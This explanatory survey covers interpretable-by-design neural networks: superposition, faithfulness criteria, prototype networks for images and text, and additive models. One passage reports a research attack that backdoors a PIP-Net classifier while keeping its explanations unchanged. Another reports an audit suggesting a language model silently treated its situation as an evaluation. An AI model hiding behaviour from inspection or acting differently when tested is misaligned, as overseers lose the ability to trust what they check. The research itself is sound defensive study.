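# Neural networks designed to be interpretable, and how well their claims have held up

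## What it means for a network to be readable by construction

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure tunes on examples. In most networks, nobody can say what any one weight is for. An inherently interpretable network is one whose makers claim that its own computation serves as its explanation, so a person needs no second method to read it. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design" among the other names for this idea. They sort the designs by what the reader sees, which may be scores for parts of the input, explicit functions, named concepts, comparisons with stored examples, or logical rules.

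### How a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The list of numbers that a layer outputs is called a hidden state. A language model splits text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and computes a hidden state for each token at each layer. Each hidden state is often thousands of numbers long.

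The network turns its last hidden state into logits, one score for each possible output. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. It computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The network then converts the logits into probabilities.

Training sets the weights. The procedure starts from random values, runs an example through the network and measures the error with a number called the loss. For a language model that predicts the next token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change,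 and repeats this with the next example.

This procedure does not reward hidden states whose entries mean something to a person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some layers the entries cannot have a meaning of their own. Applying a reversible linear mixing to a word's vector, and the reverse mixing to the weights that read it, can change every entry of the vector without changing any output. This does not work where a ReLU acts on each entry separately, so single neurons there could have a meaning of their own. Certain vision networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves, but many other neurons respond to several unrelated things.

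### Superposition

One explanation for those mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog.

The smallest interesting case has three features and a hidden state of two numbers. Each feature has an arrow of length one in the plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The hidden state is the sum of the arrows of the features that are present. A feature's reading is the dot product of its arrow with the hidden state. Any two different arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature that is present adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two.

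| Features present | Hidden state | Raw readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference and the feature is recovered exactly. With two, both are recovered at half strength, and with all three, every output is zero. The scheme therefore works well only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, superposition appeared as features became rarer, and they identify the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally rare features. Inspecting this hidden state one number at a time reveals little, because a first entry of −0.5 could mean the second feature or the third.

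Packing more features than dimensions into a hidden state can cause much less interference when the state is larger. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known bound: among *n* arrows of length one in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap cannot fall below √((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))). For three arrows in two dimensions, the bound is exactly 0.5, so the triangle is optimal. When *n* is far larger than *m*, the bound approaches 1/√*m*, which is under 0.02 for 4,096 dimensions. In four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found tens of thousands of output token vectors packed into a few thousand dimensions, with average squared overlaps that shrink roughly as 1/*m*. In their toy networks, stronger superposition also went with lower loss at the same width, so the packing that makes a network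 hard to read seems to contribute to its performance. Their evidence from real models concerns token vectors, where the list of features is known in advance; the evidence for abstract features deeper in the network is more indirect.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (November 2026) disputes the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal space. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different lengths. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) report that the ordinary neurons of language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. If their result holds widely, standard networks are less opaque than most of this literature assumes, and special architectures have less to offer.

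### Explaining afterwards or building it in

In an inherently interpretable model, the parts a person reads lie on the path from input to output, so changing them changes the answer. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use this causal necessity to distinguish such models from post-hoc methods, which are separate from the model and explain it after training. Most work on reading networks is post-hoc. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect some piece of information in a hidden state. Gao, Meng and colleagues object that a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information it detects.

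The best-known case for building readability in is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin wrote that post-hoc "explanations must be wrong", because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation with 90 per cent fidelity gives the same output as the model on 90 per cent of inputs and is wrong about the rest, and the user cannot tell which those are. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs can rely on different input variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the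 data, so a score based only on those two could have produced the same result.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well, particularly for tables of data whose columns already mean something. On records from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS found three rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

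Rudin explains such cases with the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. A finite dataset cannot identify a single best model, so many models of quite different form may perform about equally well. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes some functions that a simple model can approximate, and then a simple model is in the set too. Rudin presents this as a conjecture ("I suspect", "if this theory holds") and concedes that the simple models may be hard to find. Her main evidence is that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, which is stronger evidence that many good models exist than that some of them are simple. Most of her examples also use tabular data. For images she relies on early prototype networks, and text has no ready-made meaningful columns.

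Zachary Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that "interpretable" names several properties, and that a model can have one without another. Simulatability means that a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that there is a proof that training will arrive at a unique solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs has algorithmic transparency but lacks simulatability, and if its inputs are elaborate combinations devised by an engineer, it lacks decomposability too. Even a simple weight can be misleading, since the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Lipton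 concludes that any claim of interpretability should first define the term.

Rudin would accept much of this, since she also holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible. She and Lipton disagree about how valuable readability is. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead but considers them useful. He also worries that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks. How serious that worry is depends on how much accuracy each readable design loses, and on whether the loss grows as tasks get harder.

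AI safety researchers want readable networks so that they can verify a system's goals, a more demanding use than checking loan or bail decisions. Training shapes what a system does without anyone writing down its aims. If nobody can read the trained network, people must infer those aims from its behaviour, which may change when the system registers that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a post-hoc method that translates hidden states into sentences. In some cases the translations suggested that the model was treating its situation as an evaluation when its output did not mention one. Elhage and colleagues argue that a full list of a network's features would be a large step towards showing that it will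 never, say, deliberately deceive, but that superposition makes such a list hard to obtain.

### Five conditions

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models with readability as a training constraint, has published a testable definition of inherent interpretability. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call a model inherently interpretable only with respect to a stated kind of explanation and a stated set of interventions, which are changes an experimenter makes to an input or an internal variable. The model must then meet five conditions.

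Suppose a lender scores applicants with the linear model *score* = 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* is labeled "income" and *b* is labeled "debt", both in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with *a* = 5 and *b* = 2 scores 4. The explanation is that income contributed 10 and debt contributed −6.

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in the computation. Here *a* and *b* are the very numbers that the formula multiplies and adds. An explanation in terms of the applicant's postcode would fail, however well postcodes tracked the scores.
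2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it, within a set tolerance. It implies that cutting *b* from 2 to 1 will raise the score by 3, and it does. If the formula also contained an undisclosed term 0.5*ab*, the same cut would raise the score by only 0.5, and the explanation would fail.
3. Validity: the interventions resemble conditions that the model met in training. To see what debt contributes, an analyst might set *b* to zero. That is a fair test if the training data included people without debts. If every applicant in the data owed at least $10,000, the formula still returns a number, but the number is extrapolation.
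4. Interpretation: the labels are true. Suppose *a* comes from an earlier network that estimates income from an application form, and that the estimate also creeps up with the applicant's age. The arithmetic remains exact and the label "income" is incomplete. This is leakage, information that a named concept carries beyond what its name says.
5. Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a set fraction of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder. Add a term *r* from some unread source, so that *score* = 2*a* − 3*b* + *r*. If *r* stays near 0.1 it hardly matters. If it is usually around 40, the account of income and debt is accurate and nearly useless.

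Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. The division is useful because a model can pass every causal test and still have misleading labels.

Guide Labs has a stake in the definition. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform that runs on the company's own model, Steerling-8B, and the definition suits that kind of model. A layer that adds up the contributions of named concepts satisfies nativeness and agreement by its algebra, as the lender's formula does, so the hard evidence has to come from the other conditions. Still, each condition can count against Guide Labs as easily as against anyone else, and together they fix a meaning in advance, as Lipton asked.

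The five conditions set a fairly modest standard. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the entire model is understandable to people, only that it answers specified questions reliably. The conditions do not require simulatability, so a formula with thirty thousand labelled terms could meet all five even though no one could hold it in mind. They also do not cover how the labelled variables were computed. If a large ordinary network produces *a* from a scanned form, the lender's explanation can be faithful from *a* onwards while the computation of *a* from the form remains opaque.

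## Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an input by measuring how similar its parts are to parts of training examples, much as a birdwatcher justifies an identification by comparing a bird's beak to one in a field guide. Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues brought the idea to modern image classifiers in 2019 with ProtoPNet, which most later designs modify. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on such networks from leading venues, 42 of them about images.

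### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

The usual test for these networks is CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) used CUB-200 to train a ProtoPNet that works in five steps.

1. A backbone, which is an ordinary image network with its last layer removed, turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 patch vectors holds 128 numbers and corresponds to one square of the photograph.
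2. The network stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species, and each prototype is also a vector of 128 numbers. For every pair of prototype and patch vector, the network computes the squared distance d²: it subtracts one vector from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. With ε = 0.0001, a patch vector identical to the prototype (d² = 0) has a similarity of log(10,000), or about 9.2. At d² = 0.01 the similarity has already halved to 4.6, and at d² = 1 it is about 0.69.
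4. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. Two matching wing bars therefore count no more than one.
5. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by a set of weights for each species and adds up the products. The species with the highest total is the answer.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the last step with an imaginary classifier that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin. The prototypes are named only for the reader's convenience, since a real ProtoPNet attaches no words to them.

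| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Adds to emperor | Adds to royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 47 | 115 |

The classifier answers "royal penguin", and its explanation is that the image contains something very similar to a royal penguin's beak.

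Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained the backbone and the prototypes together, with each prototype's final weight fixed at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss combines the classification error with a term that pulls patch vectors towards prototypes of the correct class and another that pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class. The third stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero.

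The phrase "this looks like that" depends on projection. A prototype starts as a vector that corresponds to no particular image. Projection replaces it with the exact vector that the backbone computes for some real image patch, which the software can then show the user.

### ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net

ProtoTree replaces the final sum with a decision tree. Each fork tests whether one prototype is present, so the explanation of an answer is the path from the root to a leaf.

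ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, which reduces the number needed. It also scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity across the grid. A prototype that matches all parts of the picture equally well, as a patch of plain sky might, therefore scores near zero.

PIP-Net treats each of the backbone's output channels as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. The channels' scores for each patch add up to 1, so a higher score for one channel leaves less for the others. During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same patch, for example with changed colours, and the loss falls when both activate the same channel. The weights from prototypes to classes cannot be negative, so the presence of a prototype never lowers a class's score.

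Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same backbone on four datasets and scored them on 22 measures of explanation quality. The table gives some of their results for birds and for Stanford Cars, a set of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. A prototype counts as active if its similarity exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity in that image.

| Network | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Prototypes in use, birds | Active per bird photograph |
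|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 858 | 68 |

These accuracies are 5 to 10 per cent lower than those originally reported for the three networks. Schlinge and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own settings, which included shorter prototype vectors and, for PIP-Net, a coarser grid. They were testing whether the networks' readable properties persist when training is imperfect, and PIP-Net's held up best.

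The effect of prototypes on accuracy is harder to establish. Schlinge and colleagues did not train an ordinary network for comparison, though they remark that opaque models typically do better on images. Elhadri and colleagues say practitioners seldom choose prototype networks partly because their accuracy is uncompetitive and their training is slower and less stable. The best recent results on birds, around 87 per cent, are higher than those in the table. But researchers have tested these designs mostly on birds and cars, and Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, complain that there are no versions trained on ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for image classification. Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate therefore remains largely untested for prototypes at that scale.

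### Closeness without likeness

Projection guarantees that a prototype comes from a real patch, but other patches with nearby vectors may not look like that patch to a person. The backbone determines which vectors are near each other, and training shapes the backbone to separate species. Two patches may be close because they share a shape, a colour, a texture, a background or some pattern that people don't notice, and a reader can't tell which from a similarity score of 4.6.

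Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues raised this objection in their 2021 paper *This looks like that... does it?* They tested ProtoPNet on images with compression artefacts, the faint blocks and smears that appear when software shrinks an image file, and on images with adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes calculated to mislead a network. ProtoPNet's comparisons were unreliable in both cases, although the changes hardly alter what a person sees. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about the design but did not reject it.

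PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered patches to address this fault, and this appears to help. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of test images, PIP-Net's prototypes moved least. But in all three networks, a single prototype tended to match several different parts of the object across the test images, even when its meaning seemed obvious in any one photograph. HIVE, a study with human participants, also found that people's judgements of similarity clearly differed from the networks' scores.

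Several methods try to show why an image patch matches a prototype. LucidPPN processes colour separately from shape and texture, so that a user can tell which of them produced the score. ProtoConcepts displays several patches for each prototype, which narrows down what they have in common but still leaves the user to guess the concept. Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed altering one property of a patch at a time, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. This has the advantage of testing the network's own computation. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) attached prototypes to named concepts so that users can inspect what each name refers to.

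Some prototype networks include a second network, called a decoder, that turns a prototype's vector into a picture, which can also mislead. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) built a classifier for handwritten digits in which the decoded prototypes look like a 0 while the internal evidence fits a 1 better. Its predictions were still accurate, so neither the accuracy nor the picture would have alerted a user to the mismatch.

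Baniecki and Biecek took the argument furthest by giving a bird classifier prototypes made from cars. They used ProtoViT, a descendant of ProtoPNet whose backbone is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. After training it on birds, they replaced each prototype with the vector of the patch from the Stanford Cars photographs that was most similar to it in the hidden space. They then trained the network a little further on birds. As a milder test, they did the same with photographs of bird species missing from CUB-200. The table gives accuracy on the original 200 species for three backbones, averaged over five runs.

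| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best backbone, replacing every bird patch with a car patch lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In one case the network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. When Baniecki and Biecek skipped the matching step and projected prototypes onto car photographs during training, accuracy fell to between 69 and 77 per cent.

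The loss is probably small because the final layer needs only scores that differ between species. A linear layer can separate birds by their distances to 2,000 arbitrary points, so high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes resemble the things they match.

The attacker needs full access to the network, and a user who saw the whole source photographs would notice the cars, though Baniecki and Biecek point out that small cropped patches make this harder. The experiment also does not prove that the original bird prototypes were meaningless, since a prototype could carry real meaning and still have a close neighbour among thousands of car patches. Baniecki and Biecek draw a stronger conclusion, that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They mean that prototypes are useful pictures for questioning a network, much like post-hoc explanations, but offer no additional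 guarantee.

### Pixels outside the highlighted patch

The explanation also marks the part of the new photograph that matched the prototype. ProtoPNet produces this highlight by enlarging its 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image. This assumes that each patch vector describes only its own square, which is false in a deep backbone. Every layer mixes information from neighbouring positions, so after dozens of layers a vector in the final grid can depend on pixels across much of the image. ProtoPNet may therefore highlight the beak even when the score partly depends on the branch below the bird.

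In 2024 Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues built a benchmark for this fault, which they call spatial misalignment. It alters the image outside the highlighted region and measures how much the prototype's activation and the highlight's position change. If the highlight were complete, neither would change. Schlinge and colleagues ran a version of this test on the bird photographs by adding random noise outside a box around the highlight. They drew the highlights with a more careful method that traces each similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels. PIP-Net's highlights were the most reliable. ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to broader regions of the image than their highlights covered, and ProtoPool's highlights were even less reliable.

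Sacha and colleagues' own fix adds a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between the highlight on the full image and the highlight on a copy in which everything except the prototypical part is hidden. ProtoPFaith replaces the square highlight with a heat map of each pixel's share of the similarity score. It calculates the shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Unlike the first fix, ProtoPFaith changes only the picture and not what the network computes, so its heat map may be accurate but spread over half the photograph.

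Prototypes can nevertheless expose faults. In a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions, one prototype responded to coloured patches that appeared in the training photographs only beside benign lesions. Anyone who looked at that prototype could see that the network had learned to treat the patches as a sign that a lesion was benign. The ProtoPDebug tool lets a user flag such a prototype, and an extra term in the loss then keeps the network from learning it again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that accuracy may drop if the user's intuition conflicts with features that really are predictive.

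That shortcut was accidental, and Baniecki and Biecek tested whether a deliberate one would be as visible. They used PIP-Net, which has no projection step and so is immune to the car swap. They gave it a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output whenever a chosen trigger is present. To do this, they pasted a small pattern into a random corner of medical images, reversed the labels of those copies, and trained the network further on the originals and the altered copies. An extra loss term kept the internal activations for each altered image close to those for the clean one, so that the explanation would hardly change.

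Baniecki and Biecek attacked three backbones on two tasks, telling malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays. The trigger reversed 75 to 91 per cent of predictions. On skin lesions with the most modern backbone, it reversed 91 per cent, while accuracy on clean images went from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. In a second version, the "red herring", they dropped the constraint on the explanation for altered images, and the network highlighted false evidence for the wrong class. That version succeeded in 78 to 97 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the highlight sometimes fell on the trigger.

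Inspecting all the prototypes in advance would not have revealed the backdoor, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers. PIP-Net's designers also intended it to abstain when nothing in an image matches a prototype. In Baniecki and Biecek's tests, networks trained on skin lesions and X-rays accepted about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar, and never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottlenecks, which predict named attributes before the final answer, as a more secure design, but note that nobody had yet tried such backdoors on them.

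### How many comparisons settle an answer

Even if every match were meaningful, a user who sees only the strongest few might not see enough to know why the network gave its answer. In the imaginary penguin classifier, a second image might have similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal penguin's beak is again the strongest match, with the same score of 8, so an explanation that lists only the top prototype would be the same as before. But the totals are now 137 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal, so the answer has changed.

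Soria and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as a set of facts about the hidden state that guarantees the answer for any image that shares them. Their simplest procedure starts a list with the strongest prototype. Every unlisted prototype could have any similarity from zero up to the lowest listed score, so the procedure assigns each one the value that would most help a rival class. If the original answer still wins against every rival, the explanation is sufficient. Otherwise the procedure adds the next strongest prototype and checks again.

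For the first penguin image, listing only the royal's beak means the other four similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the emperor's beak, its neck patch and the black back all score 8, the royal's crest scores 0, and the emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining three similarities to at most 3. The royal then wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81, so two comparisons guarantee the answer.

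Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. For correct answers, explanations sufficient to guarantee the prediction averaged about 9 prototypes on handwritten digits, 12 on cars, 68 on cat and dog breeds, and 217 on birds. ProtoPNet's usual explanation lists about ten. They found that this was usually too few except on the digits, so nearly all standard ProtoPNet explanations are compatible with a different answer. Under Guide Labs' five conditions, the similarity scores take part in the computation, but the few shown to the user don't meet the coverage condition.

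Explanations for wrong answers were longer, averaging 352 prototypes for birds. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could serve as a warning that the network is uncertain. They also tried a second procedure, which uses the known distances between prototypes. Given these, the distance from a patch vector to one prototype limits its possible distances to all the others. This procedure lists patch-prototype pairs, and for misclassified birds it listed all 98,000 pairs.

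A follow-up, *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to designs that measure similarity differently. TesNet compares the angles between vectors, and the Gaussian version gives each prototype a width as well as a position. The table shows results for birds, using the procedure that adds prototypes strongest first.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed to guarantee the answer (average) |
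|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net does well because most of its final weights are zero and none are negative, so an unlisted prototype has few ways to help a rival class. A patient reader could make the average of eighteen comparisons. However, the number varies widely between images, and on a dataset of flowers PIP-Net needed more than a hundred by either of two comparable procedures.

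These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. The worst case may combine similarities that no photograph would produce, and a method that could rule out such combinations would need fewer comparisons. However, the guarantee covers only the steps after the backbone.

### Prototypes for text

A prototype classifier for text replaces the image backbone with a language model, which turns a whole passage into one vector. The classifier compares that vector with its prototypes and shows the user the training passages that supposedly decided the answer. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined three such designs (Proto-lm, ProtoTex and ProtoPatient) in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* and found two points where the explanation can differ from the computation.

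One difficulty is choosing which prototypes to display. Proto-lm and ProtoTex show those closest to the input, but the model's prediction also depends on the final weights. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The first adds 0.18 to the class score and the second adds 1, yet the explanation would feature the first. Negative weights make the choice harder, because a class can then win mainly through evidence against its rivals.

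Second, these designs have no projection step, so a prototype is a vector that no passage produces. To represent it, the software shows the training passage with the nearest vector, but the model does not use that passage's vector in its calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between the two vectors in Proto-lm and ProtoTex and found a gap for every prototype.

Their repair, Faithful Alignment, has one part for each fault. The explanation ranks prototypes by similarity multiplied by weight, and all weights must be positive. After training, each prototype is set equal to the vector of its nearest training passage, as in ProtoPNet. Koulogeorge and colleagues report only minor losses of accuracy, which is true on average. Across models and tasks, Proto-lm gained 0.7 points, ProtoPatient gained 0.6 and ProtoTex lost 2.9. But some individual losses were severe, so exact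 projection evidently reduced accuracy in at least one design. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ProtoTex fell from 77.6 to 63.1 per cent with one language model and from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent with another, which is little better than guessing between two answers. Exact projection also does not solve the ProtoViT problem, since a real passage's vector may be nearby for reasons that no reader would recognise.

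All of these systems sort text into a few classes. A language model that writes text needs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a direct copy of ProtoPNet would need a separate weight for each pair of prototype and token. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a design from Harvard and Guide Labs that avoids this requirement. PRISM keeps the usual transformer backbone and changes only what happens to the last hidden state.

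The network compares the hidden state *z* with every prototype by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It sets negative values to zero and keeps only the few highest. The sum of the selected prototypes, each multiplied by its similarity, approximates *z*, and the residual *r* is the difference between *z* and this approximation. The usual output weights then convert each weighted prototype and the residual into logits, so a token's logit is the sum of their contributions.

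In one of Ley and colleagues' examples, something broken in a children's story can be fixed with a little of something, and the model's likely next words include "help", "glue" and "love". Suppose the logit for "glue" is 6, with 3 from one prototype, 1 from another and 2 from the residual *r*. Switching off the first prototype while holding *r* fixed lowers the logit to 3, as the explanation predicts. This follows from the algebra, because *r* is defined as *z* minus the approximation, and the pieces would add up even if the prototypes were random. If the network recalculated *r* after the change, the residual's contribution would rise by 3 and the logit would return to 6.

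The residual is a path to the output that bypasses the readable parts, so it is a residual channel. Ley and colleagues include it to preserve accuracy, and a term in the training loss penalises its size. Two more terms pull each prototype towards its nearest hidden state and each hidden state towards its nearest prototype.

PRISM has no projection step, so by Koulogeorge and colleagues' standard its prototypes would count as unfaithfully represented. Ley and colleagues defend the omission by treating a prototype as the centre of a neighbourhood of examples. They reason that a hidden state in a language model stands for a range of possible next words, of which the training text contains only one. Their measurements suggest that the neighbourhoods are real. The average cosine was between 0.94 and 1.00 from a prototype to its nearest actual hidden state, and between 0.87 and 0.98 from a hidden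 state to its nearest prototype. However, a cosine of 0.87 still means that the vectors are about 30 degrees apart.

Unlike most of the work on images, this study has a proper accuracy baseline. Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, alongside ordinary models of matching design. PRISM's average score on standard tests was either higher than the ordinary models' or at most 2.5 percentage points lower. Suppressing chosen prototypes removed unwanted behaviours without further training or a measurable loss in text quality. Each prototype has a neighbourhood of training examples, so tracing an output to the data that influenced it was about 500 times faster than with post-hoc methods using the same memory.

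Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the prototypes from the tokens each one favours and summaries of the contexts in which it is most active. Ley and colleagues offer these names only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour.

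## Neural additive models and self-explaining networks

Prototype networks leave the user to work out what two similar patches have in common. Additive models avoid that difficulty by starting from inputs that already have names, such as a patient's age or temperature, and by giving each input a separate effect on the answer:

output = bias + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one input's contribution at every value the input can take. Each curve depends only on its own input, so *n* graphs describe the whole model.

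Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced this form in 1986 as the generalized additive model. "Generalized" means that the sum may pass through a fixed function, such as one that turns a score into a probability. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Early versions used splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined end to end and tend to smooth over sudden steps in the data. Later versions build each curve from boosted decision trees. Training adds many tiny trees one after another, each using a single input to correct part of the remaining error. The best-known program of this kind is the explainable boosting machine. Some versions also add terms for selected pairs of inputs, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a user can read as a heat map.

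Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced each curve with a small neural network that receives one input, typically with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. Training adjusts all the networks together. Their weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network, but each network has only one input and one output, so a graph fully describes the function it computes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the graphs "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction", and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to these graphs. They add in a footnote that such models are interpretable only if their inputs are.

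### Adding up a prediction

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a boosted additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model adds the values of its curves to a bias term and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The arithmetic is the same whether trees or networks supply the curves. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means a higher risk than average. The bias of about −2.2 corresponds to the overall death rate of roughly 10 per cent.

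Suppose a patient is 86 and has a very high fever and very low blood pressure, and that all the other terms add up to zero.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bias | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | about +1.00 |
| Very low diastolic blood pressure | about +1.00 |
| Total | 0.15 |

A total of 0.15 gives a 54 per cent probability of death. For a 40-year-old with the same readings, the age curve contributes −0.27, which lowers the total to −0.47 and the probability to 38 per cent.

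### The asthma pattern

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s American project to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the project tried. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

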